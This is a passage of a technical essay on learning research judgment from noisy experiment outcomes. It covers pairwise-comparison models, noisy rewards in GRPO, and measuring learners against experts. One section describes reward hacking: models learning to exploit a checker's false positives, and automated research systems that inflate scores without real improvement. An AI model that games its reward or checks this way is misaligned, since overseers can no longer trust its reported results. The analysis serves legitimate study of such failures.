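The error therefore depends on effective complexity, d, instead of the number of ideas. In the running example, the squared error of a predicted difference is roughly 6d/n after n independent comparisons. With 20 weights and 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.35 and the learner misorders about 6 percent of pairs. Reducing the share of misordered pairs to 5 percent takes roughly 1,500 comparisons, or 75,000 if d is 1,000. The 1,500 figure is close to the 1,600 derived from general learning theory for 20 weights when a perfect rule exists, though that estimate ignored constants. Both are probably too low, because they rest on the assumption that the attributes fully determine an idea's quality.

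Features can also connect separate sets of records. Datasets that pair ideas only within one leaderboard or paper form a network of disconnected pieces. Bong and Rinaldo point out that if each item has its own quality, no amount of data can rank items in one piece against items in another. Sharing 20 feature weights across all the pieces makes these comparisons possible, because every piece provides evidence about the same weights.

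However, the learner can find an attribute's weight only from pairs of ideas that differ in that attribute. If a laboratory only compares changes to the training data with each other, the attribute "alters the data" cancels out of every difference. The learner might then rank these changes very well but have no basis for choosing between one of them and a change in the learning rate.

### Pairs that share a run

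A laboratory that has run 100 changes once each can form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, but the labels aren't independent because each run appears in 99 pairs. If a run was lucky, its idea wins too many of those pairs. When two measured gaps share a run, their noise has a correlation of one half. Cattelan reviews models that handle this dependence by adding a random effect for each object, which here would represent the luck of its single run.

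Because of this dependence, the 4,950 labels never contradict one another. The idea with the highest score beats all the others, the second-highest beats all but one, and so on, as if there were no noise. The Bradley-Terry model with a separate quality for each idea then has no solution. It has one only if, for every split of the ideas into two groups, some idea in each group has beaten one in the other, a condition that Bong and Rinaldo give and Ford proved in 1957. The top idea has never lost, so raising its estimated quality always makes the labels more probable, and no finite value is best. Adding a penalty for large qualities, an option that Negahban and colleagues describe, produces finite estimates but doesn't supply the missing information.

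The 4,950 score differences among the 100 changes all follow from just 99 of them, such as those between the first change and each of the others. For estimating weights, they are worth about as much as 99 differences that each come from two fresh runs. If the laboratory kept only the winner of each pair, those labels still give the complete ranking of the 100 scores. When the true gaps are small compared with the noise, the ranking retains 3/π, or about 95 percent, of the information in the scores, and the 4,950 labels are worth roughly 150 independent ones.

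It is therefore worth using every pair, since splitting the same 100 runs into separate pairs would give only 50 labels. But standard errors calculated as if the 4,950 labels were independent will be nearly six times too small. The 1,500 independent comparisons in the earlier example would take 3,000 runs in separate pairs, or about 1,000 runs if the learner uses all the pairs those runs form.

Shared runs can also spoil a test of the learner. If the laboratory sets aside a random tenth of the pairs for testing, nearly every run in those pairs will also appear in training. A flexible learner can then score well by memorizing which runs got high scores, including those that were just lucky. The laboratory should instead set aside whole ideas and test only on pairs in which both ideas are new to the learner.

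### What the winner leaves out

A win/loss label records the sign of a measured gap and discards its size. To see how much this loses, measure gaps in units of their noise, so that the noise has a variance of 1 and a measured gap provides one unit of information. Near a tie, the chance of winning rises by 0.399 per unit of true gap, which is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. The label itself has a variance of 1/4. Its information is therefore

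0.399² / 0.25 = 2/π ≈ 0.64,

so about 157 labels do the work of 100 measured gaps.

Recording only the winner loses more information when the true gap is wide, because the winner is then predictable but the size of the lead is not. In the running example, the label retains 53 percent of the information for a true gap of half a point, 30 percent for a full point, and about 48 percent on average over all pairs. A learner that used the scores could learn as much from about half as many independent comparisons, or 750 instead of 1,500.

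Shah and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, the error depends on the number of ideas and comparisons in the same way for labels and scores. Keeping the scores therefore helps about as much in a large dataset as in a small one. A twofold gain is much smaller than the uncertainty about effective complexity, but it requires no extra work if the scores are already in the logs.

The same paper shows that a person's direct comparison of two things can be less noisy than the difference between their numerical judgments of each. When workers judged directly which of two circles was larger, they were wrong 6 percent of the time. When they estimated each area separately and the researchers compared the estimates, the error rate was 17 percent, and the workers took nearly twice as long. When an experiment determines which idea won, the label has no such advantage, because it comes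 from the scores. It therefore makes sense to ask people which idea is better, but to keep the scores from experiments.

Score gaps on different tests may not be comparable, though, and one failed run that scores near chance can distort a fit to the raw numbers. Recording each result as a grade is a reasonable compromise, and Cattelan describes extensions of both models that allow it. Four grades (a clear or narrow win for either idea) retain about 88 percent of the information in the scores when gaps are small. The best cutoff between narrow and clear is about one standard deviation of the noise in the gap, which is 0.7 points in the running example.

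### When the model is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that, for a given goal, one number per idea is enough to predict every comparison. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines the case where this assumption is false. With enough data, the fit converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model. The closest model is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average loss in log-likelihood from using the model's win probabilities instead of the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the records.

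The choice of pairs therefore affects what the learner concludes as well as how fast it learns. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the ideas equal quality and predicts 50 percent for every comparison. If the laboratory never compares A with C, the model predicts that A beats C 85 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent. The laboratory could not detect this error from its records, because the model fits the other two pairs perfectly.

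Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of artificial comparisons among 16 items. The first set followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the second departed from it but had the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. The estimated qualities approached the same values in both sets, so much of the remaining error in the second came from the model's form, which more data can't correct.

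They also show that the model is exactly right when, for a given goal, the winning and losing items come independently from two separate sources. A pair breaks this condition if the winner was made by editing the loser. Research records contain many such pairs because people often repair a failed idea and run it again. These pairs may still be useful, but a laboratory should check the learner's accuracy on them separately.

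A learner can also do badly because its training pairs differ from the ones it later has to judge. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple scoring models on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections of preferences between chatbot answers, then tested them on UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with 82 percent of the test labels. The models trained on two collections focused on safety agreed with only 74 and 75 percent, although they separated the answers in a pair by nearly as wide a margin. The pairs in those two collections seldom differed in the ways that mattered in the test. The fourth collection, SHP, covered those differences better, and its model reached 78 percent despite narrower margins. A laboratory whose archive consists mostly of small adjustments to the learning rate should expect a similar drop in accuracy when it uses the learner to judge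 ideas for new training data.

Even a model that predicts winners perfectly may not rank ideas the way a laboratory wants. Bradley-Terry assigns a higher quality to a recipe that usually beats its rival, even if occasional failed runs lower its average score below the rival's. For such recipes, a laboratory that cares about the average would need to train on scores or compare averages over several runs.

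## Using noisy outcomes as rewards

Besides being fitted to recorded winners, a model can learn from experiments through reinforcement learning. It produces an answer, receives a reward for it, and becomes more likely to give answers like the ones that received the highest rewards. Many language models learn mathematics and programming this way, and researchers have tested what happens when some of the rewards are wrong.

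### Two ways to reward a model

A lab can show the model two proposals, ask which will win, and reward an answer that matches the recorded winner. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies this method to forecasts of events. The lab can also ask the model for an idea, run the experiment, and use the score as the reward. Si and colleagues did this with ideas for training language models.

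Rewarding predictions trains research judgment directly, and it needs fewer experiments because one recorded outcome can grade any number of answers. Rewarding ideas trains the model to propose things that score well, which takes some judgment, but every idea needs a new experiment. The model also influences what the laboratory tests, so it can drift towards ideas that score better than they deserve. A model that only makes predictions has no such influence, because its answers don't change the archive of recorded outcomes.

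### How wrong rewards weaken the signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it looks right and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, known as the baseline, from each reward. It usually also divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
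4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely.

If six of eight answers are right, each right answer ends up with 0.25 and each wrong one with −0.75, before the division. If all eight earn the same reward, each ends up with zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Now suppose the checker makes random errors, with false-positive rate ρ₊ and false-negative rate ρ₋, and let a be the share of answers that are really right. A right answer earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₊. The baseline is therefore ρ₊ + J·a on average, where J is the signal factor, 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. Subtracting it leaves

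right answers: (1 − ρ₋) − (ρ₊ + J·a) = J(1 − a)

wrong answers: ρ₊ − (ρ₊ + J·a) = −J·a.

With a perfect checker these would be 1 − a and −a, so random errors multiply the average signal by J.

Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal by a further factor, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives. When nearly all answers are right, clean rewards hardly vary but errors make them vary much more, so dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the signal more. If each reward has an independent 25 percent chance of being flipped, the signal has 49 percent of its clean strength when the model is right 60 percent of the time, and only 24 percent when it is right 95 percent of the time.

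### When learning stops or reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where many such updates lead, assuming steps so small that only the average update matters. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer, let e be the probability that the model gives the wrong one. Each step changes e by an amount proportional to

−(J/s) × e²(1 − e)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the model doesn't improve on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, its size affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

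To test this, they trained a three-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs and flipped some of the rewards. Each run went through 10,239 problems twice, with eight answers per problem, and they averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the test problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
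|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts, and the gain was roughly proportional to J. But all the runs were the same length, so we can't tell from them whether training on noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

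The two settings with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The evidence is a difference of 1.4 points at one value of J, but the formula explains it. When only 13 percent of answers are right, rewards vary much more with a checker that accepts 70 percent of the wrong answers than with one that rejects 70 percent of the right ones. J/s is 0.68 with the false positives and 1.56 with the false negatives, so the model should at first learn more than twice as fast with the false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite the result as support for their formulas for late training, but under those formulas false positives do less harm. The advantage of false negatives disappears when half the answers are right and reverses above that. Most research ideas fail, so false positives are usually the worse error for rewards, as they are for labels.

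Rad and colleagues estimate that a learner with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as one with clean rewards, whereas the inflation factor for the same J is four. Their estimate is lower because it ignores the random part of each update. J doesn't shrink this part, and over many updates it pushes the model off course. To make the same progress without straying further, the learner also has to halve its step size, so it needs four times as many steps.

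Noise can also lower the final accuracy, however long the model trains. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this happens when training penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as many recipes do. In the version of training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If clean rewards take a model from 50 to 90 percent, rewards with J = 0.5 take it only to 75 percent. Halving the penalty would restore the 90 percent but would make training less stable.

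### One wrong label, many wrong rewards

The formulas above assume that the checker's errors are independent across answers. This fits a laboratory that rewards ideas, because each idea has its own run, with its own noise. But when predictions are rewarded, if the archive lists the wrong winner for a pair, every answer about that pair gets the wrong reward.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that such errors have a simple effect. Reversing all the rewards in a group changes the sign of every result in step 3 but not its size. If this happens with probability η, the average update is

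(1 − η) × (clean update) − η × (clean update) = (1 − 2η) × (clean update).

This is exactly J times the clean update, with no further loss from the standard deviation. Separate errors can also give different rewards to equally correct answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, so the model should learn nothing from them. If each reward has a 10 percent chance of flipping, at least one flips in 57 percent of such groups, and the algorithm then pushes the model away from a correct answer.

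Experiments so far are consistent with this. Plesner and colleagues trained two models on short programming problems and flipped 10 percent of the rewards. Flips that affected a whole group lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points from flipping individual samples. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

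In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards for whole questions at much higher rates. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. Its score on MATH-500, a standard 500-problem test, rose from about 5 percent to 75.9 percent with clean rewards, and to 72.0 percent when they flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Training failed when they flipped 50 percent, where J is zero.

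This is surprisingly little damage for J = 0.2, which implies an inflation factor of 25. But Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. One possible reason is that a weaker model finds fewer right answers to learn from, so the random part of its updates can ruin it before the average part has much effect.

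For predictions, the number of pairs matters more than the number of answers. If a pair's label is wrong, collecting 80 answers about that pair instead of eight answers doesn't correct it. The extra answers only give a more precise estimate of which answers agree with that label. A laboratory should therefore apply the inflation factor to the number of independent outcomes in its archive, and not count repeated answers as additional data.

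### Errors that the model can learn to exploit

Random errors are fairly harmless because they depend only on whether the answer is right. If J is positive, the model can raise its average reward only by being right more often. But if the checker tends to accept wrong answers with some particular property, the model can also raise its reward by giving its answers that property, whether or not they improve. As it does, the false-positive rate rises and J falls. A checker that starts with 5 percent false positives and no false negatives has a J of 0.95, but J approaches zero if the model learns to get nearly all of its wrong answers accepted.

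Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems whose true answers they knew. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did consistent false negatives, because the model could usually find another way to give the right answer. Consistent false positives were worse. In some runs accuracy stopped rising early, because almost every answer earned the full reward and the baseline cancelled it. In others accuracy fell, in one case to below 1 percent, because the rewarded property was associated with wrong answers.

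The error rate at the start didn't predict these results. One checker accepted a strictly smaller range of wrong answers than another, yet training with it went worse. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make training slower instead of letting it plateau, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude, from the wider literature, that whether the model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how common the error is. They find that consistent errors the model can't exploit either lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage. Wrong labels in an archive of past experiments are mostly of this kind. If the records undervalue new methods, a predictor may learn that bias and its judgment will suffer, but its predictions don't add more such records to the archive.

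A model rewarded for its own ideas can make the problem worse. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes automated research systems that settle on a narrow set of changes because these reliably raise the measured score, even when they don't improve the underlying system. Si and colleagues had to rewrite part of their scoring code during development, after a flaw in it repeatedly inflated proposals' scores.

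False negatives can also misdirect a model that proposes ideas. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the average score of the ideas rose during training but the best score didn't, and the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. Experiments that failed to run earned zero. When Si and colleagues tested ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet on one of their tasks, 84 percent ran successfully if the same model wrote the code, but only 42 percent did if GPT-5 wrote it. A reward of zero therefore often reflected the programming and not the idea. To avoid a false negative in research, a model may have to give up a more ambitious idea for a simpler one, whereas in arithmetic it can write the same answer differently.

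### How many runs a reward needs

When the reward is a score, the noise is the run-to-run noise σ. Suppose two ideas have true average scores that differ by Δ, and the laboratory runs each n times. The difference between their measured averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To rank the ideas correctly with a probability of 95 percent, Δ must be at least 1.645 times this error, so

n = 2 × 1.645² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 5.4 σ²/Δ².

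In the running example, σ is 0.5 points. Proposals A and B differ by 0.5 points, so the laboratory would have to run each six times. Ideas that differ by 0.1 points would need 136 runs each.

A learner doesn't need to settle every such comparison, because it can pool evidence from many similar ideas that the laboratory tested only once each. The laboratory needs the full number of runs only to judge a particular idea that has little in common with the others.

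Using scores as rewards also preserves more of the signal than using wins and losses. Run-to-run noise doesn't change an idea's average score, so it weakens the signal only through the division by the standard deviation. If the true effects in a large group have a standard deviation of τ, the noise multiplies the signal by

τ / √(τ² + σ²),

which is 0.71 in the running example. But this factor falls as the model's ideas become more alike. If τ within a group drops from 0.5 to 0.1 points, the factor drops to 0.20, and only 4 percent of the variance in the rewards comes from real differences between ideas. The division still stretches these rewards to the usual size, so the model continues to make full-sized updates that are mostly luck. A laboratory can reduce this problem by dividing by a fixed number instead.

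*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gives another reason to drop the division when a model predicts probabilities. A confident wrong forecast should receive a much larger penalty than a cautious wrong one. The division scales every question's rewards to the same spread, which weakens that penalty and encourages overconfidence.

### Why mathematics may be an easy case

Checking the answer to a mathematics problem takes almost no computation, so training can use enough rewards for random errors to average out. Each of Rad and colleagues' training runs used about 164,000 rewards. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that computing the rewards for one batch of ideas for training a small language model took 1,024 graphics processors, eight for each idea. Each such experiment ran for 25 minutes in Si and colleagues' set-up, so 164,000 rewards would take about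 550,000 processor-hours, even though these experiments are small by the standards of a leading laboratory.

Good ideas are also rarer than right answers. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when successes are rare, an update often depends on a single success and is therefore very noisy. If 5 percent of ideas help, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no useful idea. If noise flips 25 percent of outcomes, 86 percent of rewarded ideas are useless. The average update still points in the right direction, but this may show only after a great many groups.

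Mathematics scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with whether the rewards are correct. When Lv and colleagues rewarded typical phrases of careful reasoning and never checked the answer, their model still reached 70.2 percent on MATH-500. With correct rewards it reached 75.9 percent, and with 40 percent of those rewards flipped it reached 72.0 percent. Flipping the rewards therefore removed about two thirds of the gain from checking answers, which looks much more serious than a drop of about four points.

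Some models may have been trained on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison with newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards produced stable gains. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so it is hard to tell whether their findings apply to other models. Predicting new experiments is probably more like the new calculations than like MATH-500, because the model can't rely on remembered answers.

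The errors in a research archive are also more persistent. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up, so a model that saw a problem several times usually got the correct reward more often than the wrong one. A wrong label in an archive stays the same on every pass, and a flexible model may eventually memorize it.

A laboratory can test how random errors affect its own learner without running new experiments. It flips a random 10 percent of the labels in its archive and retrains the model. This multiplies J by 0.8 whatever the original flip rate was, so by the inflation factor it should do as much harm as discarding 36 percent of the outcomes. If the model trained on the flipped labels does clearly worse than one trained on a random 64 percent of the original archive, noise harms this learner more than the theory predicts, and the laboratory should plan for more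 outcomes.

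## Measuring the expert and comparing the learner with it

A learner has overtaken the expert when it picks the truly better idea more often than the expert does on the same pairs. A laboratory can't observe this directly because it has to score both against recorded winners, some of which are wrong.

### Correcting accuracy for wrong labels

An expert's agreement with noisy labels follows the same formula as a rule's disagreement with them. If the expert picks the truly better idea in a fraction a of pairs, and the labels have a symmetric flip rate of η, the measured accuracy is

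η + a(1 − 2η),

and solving for a gives

a = (measured accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η).

If the expert agrees with 60 percent of the labels and the flip rate is 15 percent, a is 0.45/0.70, or about 64 percent. Even a perfect expert would agree with only 85 percent of the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) generalizes this correction to a marker that accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at different rates. In the notation used here, the correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured accuracy and divides the result by the signal factor, J.

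Dividing by a small number magnifies every error, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. With 200 predictions, the 95 percent interval around that 64 percent runs from about 55 to 74. If the flip rate were 40 percent, the same measured score would correspond to a true accuracy of 100 percent, and the lower end of the interval would be 66.

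These intervals treat the flip rate as known. If an expert measures 70 percent and the flip rate could be anywhere from 20 to 30 percent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 83 to 100 percent, even before accounting for the limited number of predictions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied this kind of correction to two groups of results and found that 48 hand-checked labels per group were too few for a precise corrected figure. Even if all 48 checks found no mistakes, the error rate could still be 6 percent.

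Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisy test examples it takes to match one clean example when measuring a predictor's accuracy, and found the number surprisingly low at realistic error rates. By the formula above, measuring an expert who is right 65 percent of the time takes about 2.1 noisy pairs per clean pair at a flip rate of 15 percent, and 4.3 at 25 percent. For a predictor that is right 95 percent of the time, it takes 17 at the 25 percent flip rate.

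The correction also assumes that the expert's mistakes have nothing to do with the errors in the labels. Close pairs break this assumption, because they are hard for the expert and noisy in the records. In the running example, imagine an expert whose judgment is exactly as good as one more run of each idea. This expert picks the truly better idea 75 percent of the time and agrees with two-thirds of the labels, but the formula turns that two-thirds into 83 percent. If the true gaps, the noise and the expert's impressions all follow bell curves, a better correction is

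a = 1 − arccos(r)/π, where r = cos(π(1 − measured accuracy)) / cos(πη).

Here r is the correlation between the gap the expert expects and the true gap. This version gives the correct 75 percent and lowers the 64 percent in the first example to 61. If we assume nothing about how the two kinds of error are related, the true accuracy can be up to η above or below the measured accuracy, so the true accuracy behind the measured 60 percent could be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent.

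### Experts who agree and are wrong

Agreement between experts doesn't show that they are right, because experts with the same training can share the same mistakes. It is used because experimental outcomes are harder to get. If two people agree on 77 percent of pairs, exactly one of them is right on each of the other 23 percent, so their average accuracy can't exceed 88.5 percent. It could be as low as 11.5 percent if they are both wrong whenever they agree.

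Companies often test two versions of a web page on real visitors to see which sells more. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests looked at screenshots from 50 of them and guessed the winners. They agreed with one another well above chance, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That corresponds to giving the same answer on about 76 percent of the tests if both answers are equally common. But they picked the actual winner 48.5 percent of the time. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right, and the guesses they felt sure about were no more accurate. Dooskin calculates that the fifteen were equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

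The paper comes from a company that sells a competing prediction tool. With only 50 tests, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 58 percent, and screenshots may leave out most of what determines a sale. The finding that the experts agreed with each other is more reliable, and they agreed so often that nobody looking only at their answers would have suspected a problem.

Average accuracy can also hide experts' ability to tell which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts and language models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 20 percent of the time and the models between 14 and 26 percent. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered predictable, while the models stayed near 20 percent throughout. This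 made the experts far more useful for deciding which experiments to skip. A laboratory should therefore record a confidence with every prediction. It should also check that confidence against outcomes, because the web practitioners' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

### TASTE, a benchmark of preferences

In August, the AI company Anthropic published *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set of three, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues then measured how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the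 two people in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement reached 68 percent only when they had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which fell slightly counting all confidence levels together. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57 percent. The 68 percent comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be as low as 57 or as high as 79.

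For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences from after the discussion where the scores differed by at least two points. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77 percent of the time. This figure ranges from 70 to 82 percent depending on which surplus pairs the cap removes, and a stricter method that covers only 50 of the pairs gives 83 percent. The 77 percent may be somewhat too high, because Baig and colleagues judged the filters by how much they raised agreement in the same data. One researcher also supplied about 40 percent of the labels.

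The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels, which isn't strong evidence of any ability. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60 percent on average. The 19 scores have a mean of 52 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, which is what guessing would produce. Some signs suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69 percent on pairs written for different questions. On pairs written for the same question it scored only 31 percent, apparently because it favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although it was instructed not to.

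The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain, because four proposals still appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, the researchers agreed with the labels about 70 percent of the time, and Fable 5 agreed with them 62 percent of the time.

More importantly for research judgment, the labels are preferences, not experimental results. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the 77 percent measures agreement and is little evidence of how often these researchers would pick the project that turns out better. A model that matched every label would copy the researchers' mistakes too, and the benchmark could not show a model overtaking them. In transcripts of the discussions, 23 percent of 129 disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and experiments could settle many of those. Another 21 percent came from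 giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, which no experiment can settle, and 17 percent came from one person misreading the text.

### What current models predict without training

An October study by Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used real results from 288 ideas for improving solutions to eight old competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. The competitions came from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Three language models proposed the ideas and carried them out, starting from a solution that would have placed near the middle of the competition. Five models then saw the task, the existing code and its score, the idea and the resulting code change, and predicted the new score. None of the five had been trained on earlier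 outcomes from these experiments, so their accuracy is roughly a learner's starting point.

Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 ideas that failed or got no usable prediction, then divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all changes on the same task.

| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
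| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

An R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and measured changes. If both sets of changes follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would predict the recorded winner in about 75 percent of random pairs.

The sampling makes the directions look easier to predict than they would be in a laboratory, where everyone who proposes a change intends it to help. To balance good and bad outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be plausible changes that would make the score worse. Someone who knew only which request produced each idea could have predicted the direction correctly up to 74 percent of the time. The predicting models weren't told this, but an idea written to fail may read differently from one written to succeed.

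Small changes were hard to predict. Many ideas moved the score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and every model did better when these were left out. The direction of such a small change may depend on how the data happened to be split. Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 explained 94 percent of the variance on a task that involved finding toxic comments and 39 percent on one that involved dog breeds. The three strongest models did worse when they saw the idea without the code, as researchers usually do when they choose what to implement.

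All five models predicted changes that were too large on average, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate the size of changes. They base this on the average prediction for a true change of two standard deviations, which was only 1.2 even for the best model. But any sensible forecaster with incomplete information predicts less extreme values than those that occur. A fairer test is to take the changes a model predicted to be a given size and see how large they were on average. For Opus 5.5, they were about 0.8 times the predicted size (R² divided by the slope of the fitted line, or 0.49/0.61), so its predictions were somewhat too large. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four.

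It is unclear how close any of them came to the best possible score, because each idea ran only once. If the noise were as large as in the running example, even a forecaster who knew every idea's true effect would explain only half of the variance, and Opus 5.5's score would be close to the best possible. The noise was probably smaller, and it must have been smaller on the toxic-comment task, where an R² of 0.94 would otherwise have been impossible. In a separate experiment, two models implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. However, 25 pairs of results were identical, which suggests that much of the code fixed its random seed, so this check would miss part of the noise. Unlike some of the studies of trained models, this study included no human forecasters, so it can't show whether an expert would have done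 better.

### How large the test must be

To compare a learner with an expert, a laboratory should give both the same pairs. As when a learner chooses between two rules, only the disputed pairs matter. Let b be the number of disputed pairs on which the label favours the learner and c the number on which it favours the expert. McNemar's test, from 1947, treats the learner as better if

(b − c) / √(b + c)

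exceeds 1.96, for the usual 5 percent threshold. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples.

Label noise doesn't change how often the learner and the expert disagree, but it makes their measured shares of correct answers on those disagreements more even. Suppose they disagree on 40 percent of pairs, with only the learner right on 25 percent of all pairs and only the expert right on 15 percent. The true accuracy gap is 10 points. With a flip rate η of 25 percent, only the learner matches the label on 22.5 percent of all pairs, and only the expert does on 17.5 percent. The measured gap is therefore 5 points, which is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2η. Noise shrinks the gap between two rules by the same factor.

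If the predictors disagree on a fraction D of pairs and the measured gap is expected to be g, an 80 percent chance of detecting it takes about

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − g²))² / g²

pairs. For D = 0.4 and a true gap of 10 points, this is about 310 pairs with clean labels and 1,250 with a flip rate of 25 percent.

| Flip rate | True gap of 20 points | True gap of 10 points | True gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
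| 0% | 76 | 310 | 1,250 |
| 15% | 160 | 640 | 2,600 |
| 25% | 310 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 35% | 870 | 3,500 | 14,000 |

These numbers fall if the learner and the expert disagree less often. If they disagree on only 20 percent of pairs, a clean test for a 10-point gap needs about 155 pairs. The numbers rise if the disputed pairs are closer than average, as they probably are, because only the flip rate among disputed pairs affects the comparison. The numbers also assume that pairs are independent, so each idea should appear in only one pair.

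At ten minutes each, 1,250 predictions would take one expert more than 200 hours. The laboratory can divide the pairs among several experts, but then it is testing the learner against their average. It can also run each idea in the test three times instead of once. In the running example, this lowers the flip rate to 17 percent and the number of pairs to about 700, but raises the number of runs from 2,500 to 4,200. This is worthwhile when expert time costs more than computing. The laboratory should name the experts before seeing the scores. If it picks the best of five afterwards, some of that person's lead will be luck, and the learner will have to beat an inflated score.

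### Signs of a false win

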